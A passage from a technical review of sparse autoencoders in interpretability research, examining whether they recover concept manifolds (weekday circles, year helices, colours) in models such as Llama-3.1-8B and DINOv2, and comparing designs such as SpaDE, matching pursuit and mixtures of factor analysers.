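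To predict the next word, the network therefore has to distinguish subject nouns from object nouns. An SAE with one latent for each would capture this distinction, which may be more useful to the network than the single category "noun" found in grammar textbooks. But if subjects and objects were equally common, each latent would have a recall of 1/2 for "noun" and an F1 of at most 2/3.

### Ten classes of images

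Labels are a bigger problem in the test on DINOv2, an image model that learned without labels. Hindupur and colleagues used Imagenette, which has ten classes of images, including tench (a fish), English springer (a dog) and French horn. They took 1,500 images per class, and DINOv2 turned each image into 261 tokens, 256 for patches and five that belong to no particular patch. They trained SAEs with 200 latents on all these tokens for 50 passes over the data and calculated F1 scores for each class.

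The ReLU and JumpReLU scores varied by class, which Hindupur and colleagues again attribute to differences in linear separability. This explanation is hard to believe at the level of whole images, because linear classifiers trained on DINOv2's activations sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes with more than 80 per cent accuracy, and the ten classes in Imagenette are among the easier ones to tell apart.

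Individual patches may be harder to separate, but the class label is a questionable target for them. A photograph of a tench may also show grass, water and the hands of the person holding the fish. Suppose every patch takes the label of its image, and the fish fills 30 per cent of the patches in each tench image. A latent that is active on exactly the fish patches then has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46 even though it detects fish without error. A latent for hands or eyes would score worse still, because these appear in several classes. SpaDE had perfect scores on four classes, so a latent could cover a whole class under the scoring that Hindupur and colleagues used. It is unclear whether an SAE should have such a latent, since DINOv2's training did not require the model to represent these ten categories.

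The small number of latents also limits the result. The autoencoder here had only 200 latents to reconstruct an activation of 768 entries, or 20 latents per class to cover every object part, texture and background. With so few, sharing latents between classes is sensible, but it lowers their F1 on any one class, whatever the geometry. The toy test of separability, by contrast, used 128 latents for six clusters in a plane.

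In both the grammar and the image test, whole codes distinguished concepts much better than single latents did. Hindupur and colleagues found that all the SAEs gave largely dissimilar codes to different parts of speech and to different image classes. The same latents were often active on several concepts, but in different combinations.

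## Are these concepts lost, or only spread over many latents?

An SAE has not lost a concept if its whole code distinguishes that concept, even when no single latent matches it. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that an SAE that reconstructs a concept accurately must have kept the concept's geometry, so the important question is how its latents divide that geometry. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs spread concepts such as years and colours over far more latents than the concepts have dimensions. Rare concepts may still be missing from the code. Some of the benefits that researchers credit to training also appear in SAEs with random parts.

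### What good reconstruction guarantees

As in the test with six clusters, an accurate SAE's code must contain all the information in its reconstruction. If the reconstructions of the seven weekdays form a circle, the code contains each day's position on that circle.

This argument holds only if the SAE accurately reconstructs the concept itself. For their main experiments, Bhalla and colleagues kept SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the overall variance, but such an SAE could still lose a concept that accounts for little of that variance.

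The guarantee also adds little, because the original activation already contains the same geometry. An SAE helps only if its code makes the geometry easier to find.

### Activations as sums of manifolds

A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved, set of activations along which a concept varies. To find examples, Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed in one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old" with 99 different ages. At layer 19, the activations for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it. Moving an activation step by step from cold to hot temperatures smoothly changed the words the model used to describe the weather.

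They then describe activations as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_n

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the network's many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For example, the activation for a sentence about a cold Monday might be the sum of a point on the weekday circle and a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray, the activation is a sum of directions, as SAEs assume. Bhalla and colleagues use the manifold model to define what it would mean for an SAE to recover a manifold. They do not claim that real networks fit it exactly.

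### Three ways to represent a circle

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed set of latents reconstructs every point on it. Formally, there must be a set S, no larger than the manifold's span dimension, such that

‖m − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point m on the manifold

where the sum runs over the latents in S. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different regions. Tiling is called shattering if the regions barely overlap and dilution if many latents overlap everywhere.

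A circle of radius 1 shows the difference between capture, shattering and dilution. For capture, the decoder's offset is (−1, −1) and two latents along the axes have the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, where θ is the angle on the circle. For shattering, 36 latents point in evenly spaced directions and each is active on its own arc of 10 degrees, which gives a normalised error of only about 0.25 per cent. For dilution, the 36 directions stay the same but each arc widens to 100 degrees.

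| Regime | Latents used for the circle | Active at one point | Which latents are active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Both, almost everywhere |
| Shattering | 36 | 1 | None |
| Dilution | 36 | 10 | Neighbours, but not opposites |

Most inputs to a language model are unrelated to any given circle, but the two-latent solution applies its offset to all of them, so both latents would have to take the value 1 on those unrelated inputs to cancel it. Four latents, one for each direction of each axis, avoid this problem, but then different latents are active on different parts of the circle. Strict capture is more practical for a circle that lies away from the origin, like a slice through the weekday cone, because three latents can then be active at every point of the circle and inactive when the concept is absent.

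### When low error implies capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that accurate reconstruction leads to capture under certain conditions. Let μ be the coherence of the decoder, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. Suppose that a manifold has span dimension k, that some k decoder directions span its subspace, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, those k directions alone reconstruct the manifold to within a constant multiple of λ. This is because any activity outside the group would have to cancel out almost exactly, which a small number of nearly perpendicular directions cannot do. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a plane, 1/5 for three dimensions and 1/7 for four.

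Real SAEs do not meet these conditions well. The proof replaces the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks the direction that best explains what remains and then refits all the coefficients, which can be negative. An SAE with non-negative latents needs at least three directions in a plane to go all the way around the origin, and any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. Coherence also depends on the most similar pair in the whole decoder, so one pair of near-duplicates breaks the condition. The theorem describes a decoder that would make capture possible, but it does not show that training is likely to find one.

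### Eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark to see what SAEs find in training. It used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each test activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at values of k from 3 to 25. They then measured how well a few latents, about as many as a manifold's span dimension, could reconstruct that manifold's contribution.

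This score peaked near k = 4 and fell on either side. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the results as shattering at low k, capture at intermediate k, and dilution at high k.

The peak is hard to reconcile with their definition of capture. At k = 4, an SAE has on average only one active latent for each of the four manifolds present, but four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions, so most of them cannot have their full set of latents active at once. The score may peak there because each latent accounts for a larger share of the reconstruction when few are active, so a small selection of them explains more.

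The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. The span dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to at most 126, so they could all fit in 128 dimensions without sharing any.

### Years, colours and temperatures in Llama

For the test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer-19 activations from 500 million tokens of text. They used five designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, a variant of BatchTopK that arranges its latents in nested groups. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and those with a set sparsity had a target L0 of 64, 128 or 256.

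They then reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of latents. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, explained variance levelled off only once the number of latents far exceeded the span dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these manifolds.

Individual latents covered recognisable regions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, reports that one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Most SAEs also had some latents that indicated which decade a year was in and others that were active on years with a particular final digit.

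Bhalla and colleagues also mapped which latent was strongest at each point in the space around the weekdays. The days had separate regions, and the shapes of those regions depended on the encoder. The TopK SAE divided the space by angle, while the SAE with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries.

Some of this apparent fragmentation may be correct. The final digit of a year is a concept in its own right, so a latent for years that end in 7 need not be a scattered piece of the helix. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds numbers using circles that repeat every ten. Since the test sentences differ only in the year, all the variation between their activations, including variation due to digits, counts as part of the "years" manifold. The activations may therefore need more than the three dimensions of a helix, and some of the extra latents may be necessary.

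### Finding the groups without labels

If the latents for one concept form a group, a researcher who doesn't know the concept has to find the group from the codes. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that two latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and that latents for distant parts of a tiled manifold may point in very different directions. They instead use the Ising model from physics to look at which latents are active together.

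Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other latents. For example, latents for snow and skiing may often be active together only because both accompany a latent for winter. A simple count would link them, but their coupling would then be zero.

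The method has five steps:

1. Encode many activations and record which latents are active on each.
2. Fit the couplings by adjusting them until the model predicts each latent's state well from the states of all the others.
3. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative, since capture produces positive couplings and shattering produces negative ones.
4. Keep a group only if a few directions account for most of the variation in its codes.
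5. Project the activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions and look at the shape.

On the toy data, the method recovered all eight kinds of shape, and the groups were clearest for k between about 8 and 16. That range fits the ten dimensions per activation better than the peak at k = 4 does. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, along which scientific text varies in how uncertain its measurements are. An intervention would show whether the model uses this manifold.

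The evidence that this method is better than simpler ones is weak. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, the top three for each of three known manifolds. Decoder similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate the manifolds. Ising couplings did well, but so did the simple probability that one latent is active given that another is. With 32,768 latents, there are more than 500 million pairs, so success on nine latents chosen using labels gives little indication of how many false groups a full search would produce.

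Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable and "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several concepts blur the pattern of joint activity. Capture and shattering produce well-defined groups, but dilution, which they found in real SAEs, does not. Goodfire also doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach and is developing new architectures for the purpose.

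Another weakness of sets of active latents is that they change with context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that texts with overlapping sets tend to be related in meaning. But adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents active on the noun alone, even when the adjective is compatible with the noun. Some of the latents that represent "dog" in one sentence may therefore be inactive in a sentence about a brown dog.

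### Unstable latents

Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling explains several known problems with SAEs, including that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents if their weights start from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30 per cent of latents were shared across starting values. If a concept is a manifold, many sets of directions can represent it equally well, and each training run may learn a different set.

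In support of this, Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes for activations from a single manifold had similar geometry. The similarity is almost unavoidable, since any two codes that allow accurate reconstruction must preserve the manifold's shape.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52 per cent of latents recurred in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent in almost none. The unstable latents of one run lay in roughly the same subspace as those of other runs, so the runs differed partly in how they divided that subspace among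 latents.

The unstable latents spread over about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole activation space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. That is much larger than a single concept manifold. The unstable latents could represent many small manifolds, but they tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation, and removing them barely affected reconstruction or the model's predictions.

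Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which 80 directions pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability. The matching rule complicates the comparison with circles, because it counts directions 45 degrees apart as a match. If two runs each place four latents evenly around a plane, every latent in one run is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other. The synthetic latents must therefore have left large gaps in the plane or pointed partly out of it, and latents spaced evenly around a circle would have looked stable. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

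### Weak steering

Raising a single latent also often has a weak or erratic effect on a model's output. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that when a latent covers one patch of a curved manifold, raising it pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the geometric part of this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the activations for each weekday, month, letter or age and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved activations either along the curve or in a straight line between two points on it, and measured how far the model's output probabilities were from a second curve fitted to its normal outputs.

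| Concept | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve kept the outputs much closer to normal. The test's design partly explains this result. A path from Tuesday to Friday along the curve passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect the model to name those days on the way. The same would happen if the weekdays were seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them, as Gupta and colleagues concluded.

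The reverse experiment is more persuasive. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to stay near the fitted curve. The activations they found followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. These results support steering along manifolds, but they don't show that curvature is why single SAE latents steer badly, because the experiments compared manifold steering with straight lines between averages.

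### When one manifold crowds out other concepts

Spreading one concept over many latents can cause an SAE to lose others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as the division of a fixed number of latents, N, among concepts. If concept i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs and has a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it receives nᵢ latents, training minimises

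Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

When every concept is a single direction, each needs only one latent, so an SAE with N latents learns the N most common concepts. A concept that forms a manifold can keep taking up latents, because each new one reduces its loss a little further. Suppose the loss on each concept falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it, and the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α). The number of concepts found then grows in proportion to N if β is greater than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many concepts.

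In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, because most of its latents went to representing the manifold. The other concepts would not be represented in the latents at all, so no method of grouping latents could recover them.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss of ReLU SAEs was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. But when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension.

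The flat boundary of a ReLU latent may explain the difference. Suppose a latent is active wherever an activation extends more than 0.9 in its direction. It covers an arc of 52 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and 127 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and it is never active on a circle of radius 0.5. Latents like this can tile a thin circle but not a broad ring. TopK latents without offsets divide space by angle and would not have this problem, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU.

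They regard this result as the strongest reason to think that real SAEs avoid the problem, because the weekday circle in language models also varies in radius. They also checked Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, for latents packed tightly along a manifold, and found that few latents had a close neighbour. In one SAE they examined more closely, the neighbours of the most tightly paired latents were never active. This is evidence against very fine tiling but not against dilution, because if a dozen latents were spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.87.

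The frequencies of real concepts are even less certain. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 by measuring how quickly latent frequencies fall in Gemma Scope SAEs. But in their formula, the slopes they measured, 0.57 to 0.74, correspond to 1 + α, so α would be negative and the problem would disappear. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are affected.

### Comparison with random latents

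An SAE that reconstructs well preserves geometry however it achieves this, so a concept's presence in its code does not show that training found it. Korznikov and colleagues offer a way to measure what training adds. They compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random SAE. One had its decoder fixed at random directions, another had its encoder's directions fixed at random, and the third held each decoder direction to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The comparison covered reconstruction and two standard tasks. In probing, a classifier detects a labelled concept from the one or five most informative latents. In causal editing, changing some latents should alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

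The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The random versions did surprisingly well on the tasks, even where their reconstruction was poor. Automatic interpretability ratings of the latents also barely differed, at 0.88 for the version with a nearly random decoder and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on causal editing and probing with one latent.

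The directions in a nearly random decoder can still move substantially toward a concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any concept perpendicular to that starting point. The nearly random decoder's good score on causal editing therefore doesn't show that learned directions are unnecessary, and the score fell to 0.55 when the decoder was completely random.

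Korznikov and colleagues also consider the defence that SAEs learn concepts through groups of latents. They reject it because, even with five latents, the best random version came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE. But in five of their six comparisons, the trained SAE's advantage was larger with five latents than with one, which is weak evidence for groups. Their tasks also involve detecting categories such as languages and professions, not recovering a shape. Applying the Ising method to an SAE with a random decoder would test the claim about manifolds more directly.

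Randomising the language model instead of the SAE gives similar reason for caution. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often get interpretability and reconstruction scores close to those for trained models. Stability across runs distinguishes trained models from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across runs fell sharply, although many latents still received plausible descriptions.

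## Do encoders that go beyond a single linear map recover them?

Some of these encoders recover such concepts in tests on artificial data. Hindupur and colleagues built an encoder called SpaDE, whose latents isolated clusters that no flat boundary could separate. More of its latents were active for concepts of higher dimension. But the tests contained only mutually exclusive concepts, which suit SpaDE because it looks for the nearest of many learned points. Other researchers have replaced the single linear map with matching pursuit, a mixture of Gaussian regions, or quadratic latents. These three designs have promising results on real networks, though each relies on its own assumptions about the shape of concepts.

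### Distances and sparsemax

SpaDE (short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder) scores latents by distance. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a learned point in activation space, and its score is

vᵢ = −β‖x − wᵢ‖²

so the nearest prototype has the highest score. Training adjusts the positive number β along with the prototypes.

A function called sparsemax turns the scores into a code. It projects them onto the probability simplex, the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. In practice, it subtracts the same number τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

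zᵢ = max(vᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that Σ zᵢ = 1

For the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), keeping all three latents active would require a τ of (1.5 − 1)/3, or about 0.17, which would make the third entry negative. With only the first two active, τ is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2 and the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Nothing in this rule fixes the number of active latents, which depends on the gaps between the scores.

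| Scores | Code | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.43, 0.33, 0.23) | 3 |

With three latents, the simplex is a triangle. Its corners are codes with one active latent, its edges are codes with two, and its interior contains codes with all three. A larger β widens the gaps between scores and makes the code sparser.

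SpaDE's loss includes the penalty Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², which weights each active latent by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation. This pulls prototypes towards the data. An L1 penalty would have no effect here, because the entries of z always add up to 1. SpaDE's penalty comes from K-Deep Simplex, a form of dictionary learning that reconstructs each data point as a weighted average of nearby learned points. SpaDE likewise reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of its decoder vectors.

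SpaDE's scores are quadratic in x, but its encoder is piecewise linear. Every score contains the same term, −β‖x‖², which cancels because sparsemax depends only on the differences between scores. As long as the same latents stay active, the code is therefore a linear function of x plus an offset. SpaDE in effect uses a different linear map for each set of active latents, whereas a ReLU SAE computes its scores with one linear map for all inputs.

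### What one SpaDE latent can isolate

The formula for sparsemax implies that latent i is active exactly when

Σⱼ max(vⱼ − vᵢ, 0) < 1

In the example above, this sum is 0.4 for the second latent, which is active, and 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 for the third, which is inactive. Each difference vⱼ − vᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the condition describes a convex region with flat faces that contains the prototype wᵢ. When β is very large, this region becomes the set of points closer to wᵢ than to any other prototype.

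Suppose the clusters for cold, mild and hot weather lie at −1, 0 and 1, with a prototype on each, and β = 5. The "mild" latent is then active between −0.6 and 0.6. The TopK SAE that isolated "mild" earlier, with suitable offsets and k = 1, also compared distances to three points. Standard designs can therefore compare distances in some cases, while SpaDE does so whatever its parameters are.

Hindupur and colleagues describe SpaDE's receptive fields as local, which is true of a prototype with neighbours on all sides, like the one for mild weather. But an outermost prototype has an unbounded receptive field, because the latent with the nearest prototype is always active, however far away the activation is. For example, the "hot" latent is active at every point above 0.4.

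A single SpaDE latent has a convex receptive field, so it can isolate concepts that a ReLU SAE could isolate only with a group of latents that must all be active together. It cannot isolate a ring around another cluster, so several latents would each have to cover part of the ring. SpaDE was designed for compact concepts that lie far apart, and it would probably shatter or dilute a manifold.

### SpaDE on the four tests

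In the test with six clusters in a plane, SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on both the outer cluster and the inner one, where ReLU and JumpReLU had failed. SpaDE also gave clearly different codes to the six clusters, although it split one of them into two subgroups. This confirms that the receptive fields have the intended shape. But the task is easy for any method based on distance, because neighbouring centres are more than eleven standard deviations apart, and assigning each point to the nearest of six well-placed centres would do equally well.

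In the test with five clusters of different dimension, SpaDE used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and at one setting its L0 nearly equalled each cluster's dimension. Its reconstruction error stayed below 20 per cent on nearly all clusters. But someone studying a real network would not know the dimensions in advance, so they could not use them to find the right setting.

SpaDE's L0 also depends on scale, which did not vary in this test because all clusters had the same total variance. If β = 1 and two prototypes are 1 apart, both latents are active at every point between them. If the prototypes are 3 apart, both are active over only a ninth of that distance. A concept that is larger but otherwise identical would therefore activate fewer latents, unless training placed more prototypes inside it.

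The results on the small transformer trained on an artificial grammar are more impressive. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 on the parts of speech, and its latents rarely mixed them. The comparison favoured the other designs, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the best ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK results from a range of settings but reused the SpaDE settings they had chosen on the Gaussian clusters. SpaDE's codes also distinguished a word's position in the sentence better than the other designs' codes did.

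On the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the highest-scoring latents across the ten classes, with a perfect F1 on tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Other latents responded to parts of images, such as hands, fish fins and church windows, so scores based on class labels understate how well they work.

Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose. They warn that strong sparsity can produce latents for special cases instead of general concepts, and that latents may still mix concepts that distance does not separate.

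### When an activation contains two concepts

An activation in a language model may represent a language, a topic and a tone at once. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and SpaDE's prototypes and decoder vectors are (0, 0) for neither concept, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. An input with both concepts has the activation (1, 1). Its distance from the prototypes for A and B is 1, so it is no closer to them than the origin is. With β = 1, the code gives A and B a weight of ½ each, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), half as long as it should be. No weights that SpaDE can assign would produce (1, 1), because it lies outside the triangle formed by the three decoder vectors.

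Hindupur and colleagues prove that any data made by ordinary sparse coding with non-negative strengths also fits the simplex after rescaling and adding one decoder vector at zero, so the simplex does not limit the decoder. In the example, the strengths add up to at most 2, so doubling the decoder vectors for A and B is enough. The activation (1, 1) is then the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 0) is the average of (2, 0) and the origin.

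The theorem does not establish whether the encoder can find these codes. If the prototypes also move to (2, 0) and (0, 2), the activation (1, 1) is equally far from all three prototypes, so each latent gets a weight of ⅓ instead of the correct ½, ½ and 0. But in this small case, with β = ½ and prototypes at (0.25, 0.25), (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), the encoder gives the correct code for all four combinations of A and B.

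The loss would not favour that solution if a fourth latent were available. With β = 1 and a prototype and matching decoder vector on each of the four activations, SpaDE reconstructs everything perfectly with one active latent and a penalty of zero. It then has a latent for "A and B together" but none that is active whenever A is present. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs and many more combinations of three or more, so SpaDE soon cannot have a latent for each combination. It is an open question what SpaDE would learn then, and testing it on mutually exclusive concepts cannot settle this.

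Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, later tested SAEs on activations that represent many facts at once. They used OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts moves in Othello, a board game where each of 64 squares can be empty or hold either player's disc. They trained or obtained eight kinds of SAE with 8,192 latents each, choosing versions with roughly 220 active. They measured how far the code moved from one turn to the next and tested whether that distance could reveal an illegal move.

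They measured the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, where 0.5 is chance. The original activations scored 0.68. A Gated SAE, which decides separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is, scored highest of the SAEs at about 0.75, ahead of SpaDE. This result is weak evidence about whether SpaDE's latents match concepts, since the test used the movement of the whole code. The SAEs were also trained on different inputs, with five using the original activations and SpaDE and two others using standardised ones.

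Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original SpaDE paper. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published tests of SpaDE by an independent group or on a model trained on natural language.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, restore a step that standard encoders omit, correcting scores for what other latents already explain. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, an established algorithm for sparse coding:

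1. Start with a residual equal to the activation, minus the decoder's offset.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's value, and subtract the same multiple of the direction from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a chosen number of times.

In the earlier example of three decoder directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, matching pursuit can activate a latent that an encoder using dot products with the activation as scores would miss. For an activation of length 1 at 100 degrees, the best code combines the first two directions, but the activation's dot product with the first is −0.17, so that encoder would leave the first latent inactive. Matching pursuit starts with the direction at 120 degrees and gives its latent a value of 0.94. The residual then points to 30 degrees and has a positive dot product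 with the first direction, so the second step gives the first latent a value of 0.30. The squared error after two steps is about 3 per cent, and more steps reduce it further.

The error can never rise from one step to the next. A user can therefore change the number of steps after training, or continue on each input until the error falls below a target. The second option lets the number of active latents vary with a concept's dimension. In Costa and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, raising k above its training value could make the reconstructions of TopK SAEs worse.

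Costa and colleagues mainly tested whether SAEs recover hierarchies of concepts. Their synthetic data had 20 concepts, with 11 at the top level, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the directions of children with those of their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels separate but made siblings point partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relationships between levels and between siblings until siblings became very similar. In these data, directions at different levels were perpendicular, which suits matching pursuit because its residual is always perpendicular to the direction it has just used.

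On four image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, the matching-pursuit SAE also explained more variance than standard SAEs at the same sparsity. This gain is weak evidence about the geometry of concepts, because a better search for the code would improve reconstruction even if every concept were a single direction. The results on CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space, are more interesting. Many latents of the matching-pursuit SAE responded to both images and text, whereas most latents of the standard SAEs responded to only one of the two.

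Costa and colleagues argue that matching pursuit can reach concepts that no linear map can read from an activation, and they cite the onion codes of small recurrent networks as an example. But matching pursuit would not recover the concepts in an onion code. Scaling an activation by a positive number scales every residual by the same number, so a fixed number of steps chooses the same latents. Concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin therefore activate the same latents, as they do in a TopK SAE without offsets.

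In the earlier onion code example, where c and d are perpendicular, the sequence "dcd" contains 1.01 of d and 0.1 of c. Matching pursuit removes all of d in one step, without separating the first d from the last.

The paper that introduced the method also warns that it may work poorly on flat or categorical sets of concepts, and that choosing the best direction at each step does not guarantee the best combination.

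### Regions with their own subspaces

A mixture of factor analysers describes activations as a set of Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this statistical method to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. If an activation belongs to region k, the model approximates it as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k u

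where μ_k is the region's centre, the columns of W_k span a subspace, and u gives the activation's coordinates within it. Training chooses the regions that make the observed activations most probable. The mixture then assigns a new activation to regions according to how probable each one makes it. An activation can be divided among regions, but usually one of them accounts for it best.

The assignment depends on each region's shape as well as its centre, so the boundaries can be curved. Suppose two equally common round clouds in a plane have the same centre, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Points within about 0.3 of the centre probably belong to the narrow cloud, and points further out probably belong to the wide one. The wide cloud's region therefore completely surrounds the narrow cloud's region. Neither a half-space nor a SpaDE latent could match this arrangement.

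The mixtures handle dimension less flexibly. Shafran and colleagues trained them with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and gave every region a 10-dimensional subspace, which they chose as a compromise between detail and the resources needed for training. A region can leave some of its 10 directions almost unused, but it can't have more than 10, even if its data vary in 30 dimensions.

One region often covered only part of a concept. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions that lay close together, within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. A language model judged 670 regions and rated 61 per cent as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent with all three. A researcher still has to group regions to recover the broader concept, and a natural way to group them is by the distances between their centres.

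The mixtures did well on a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation responsible for one fact. In some tasks the fact is an attribute of a city, such as its continent, and in another it is the position of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A mask learned from labelled examples selects components, and the benchmark checks whether intervening on them changes the model's answer in the right way. The table compares the mixtures with PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and DAS, which uses labels to search for the best subspace.

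| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
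| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

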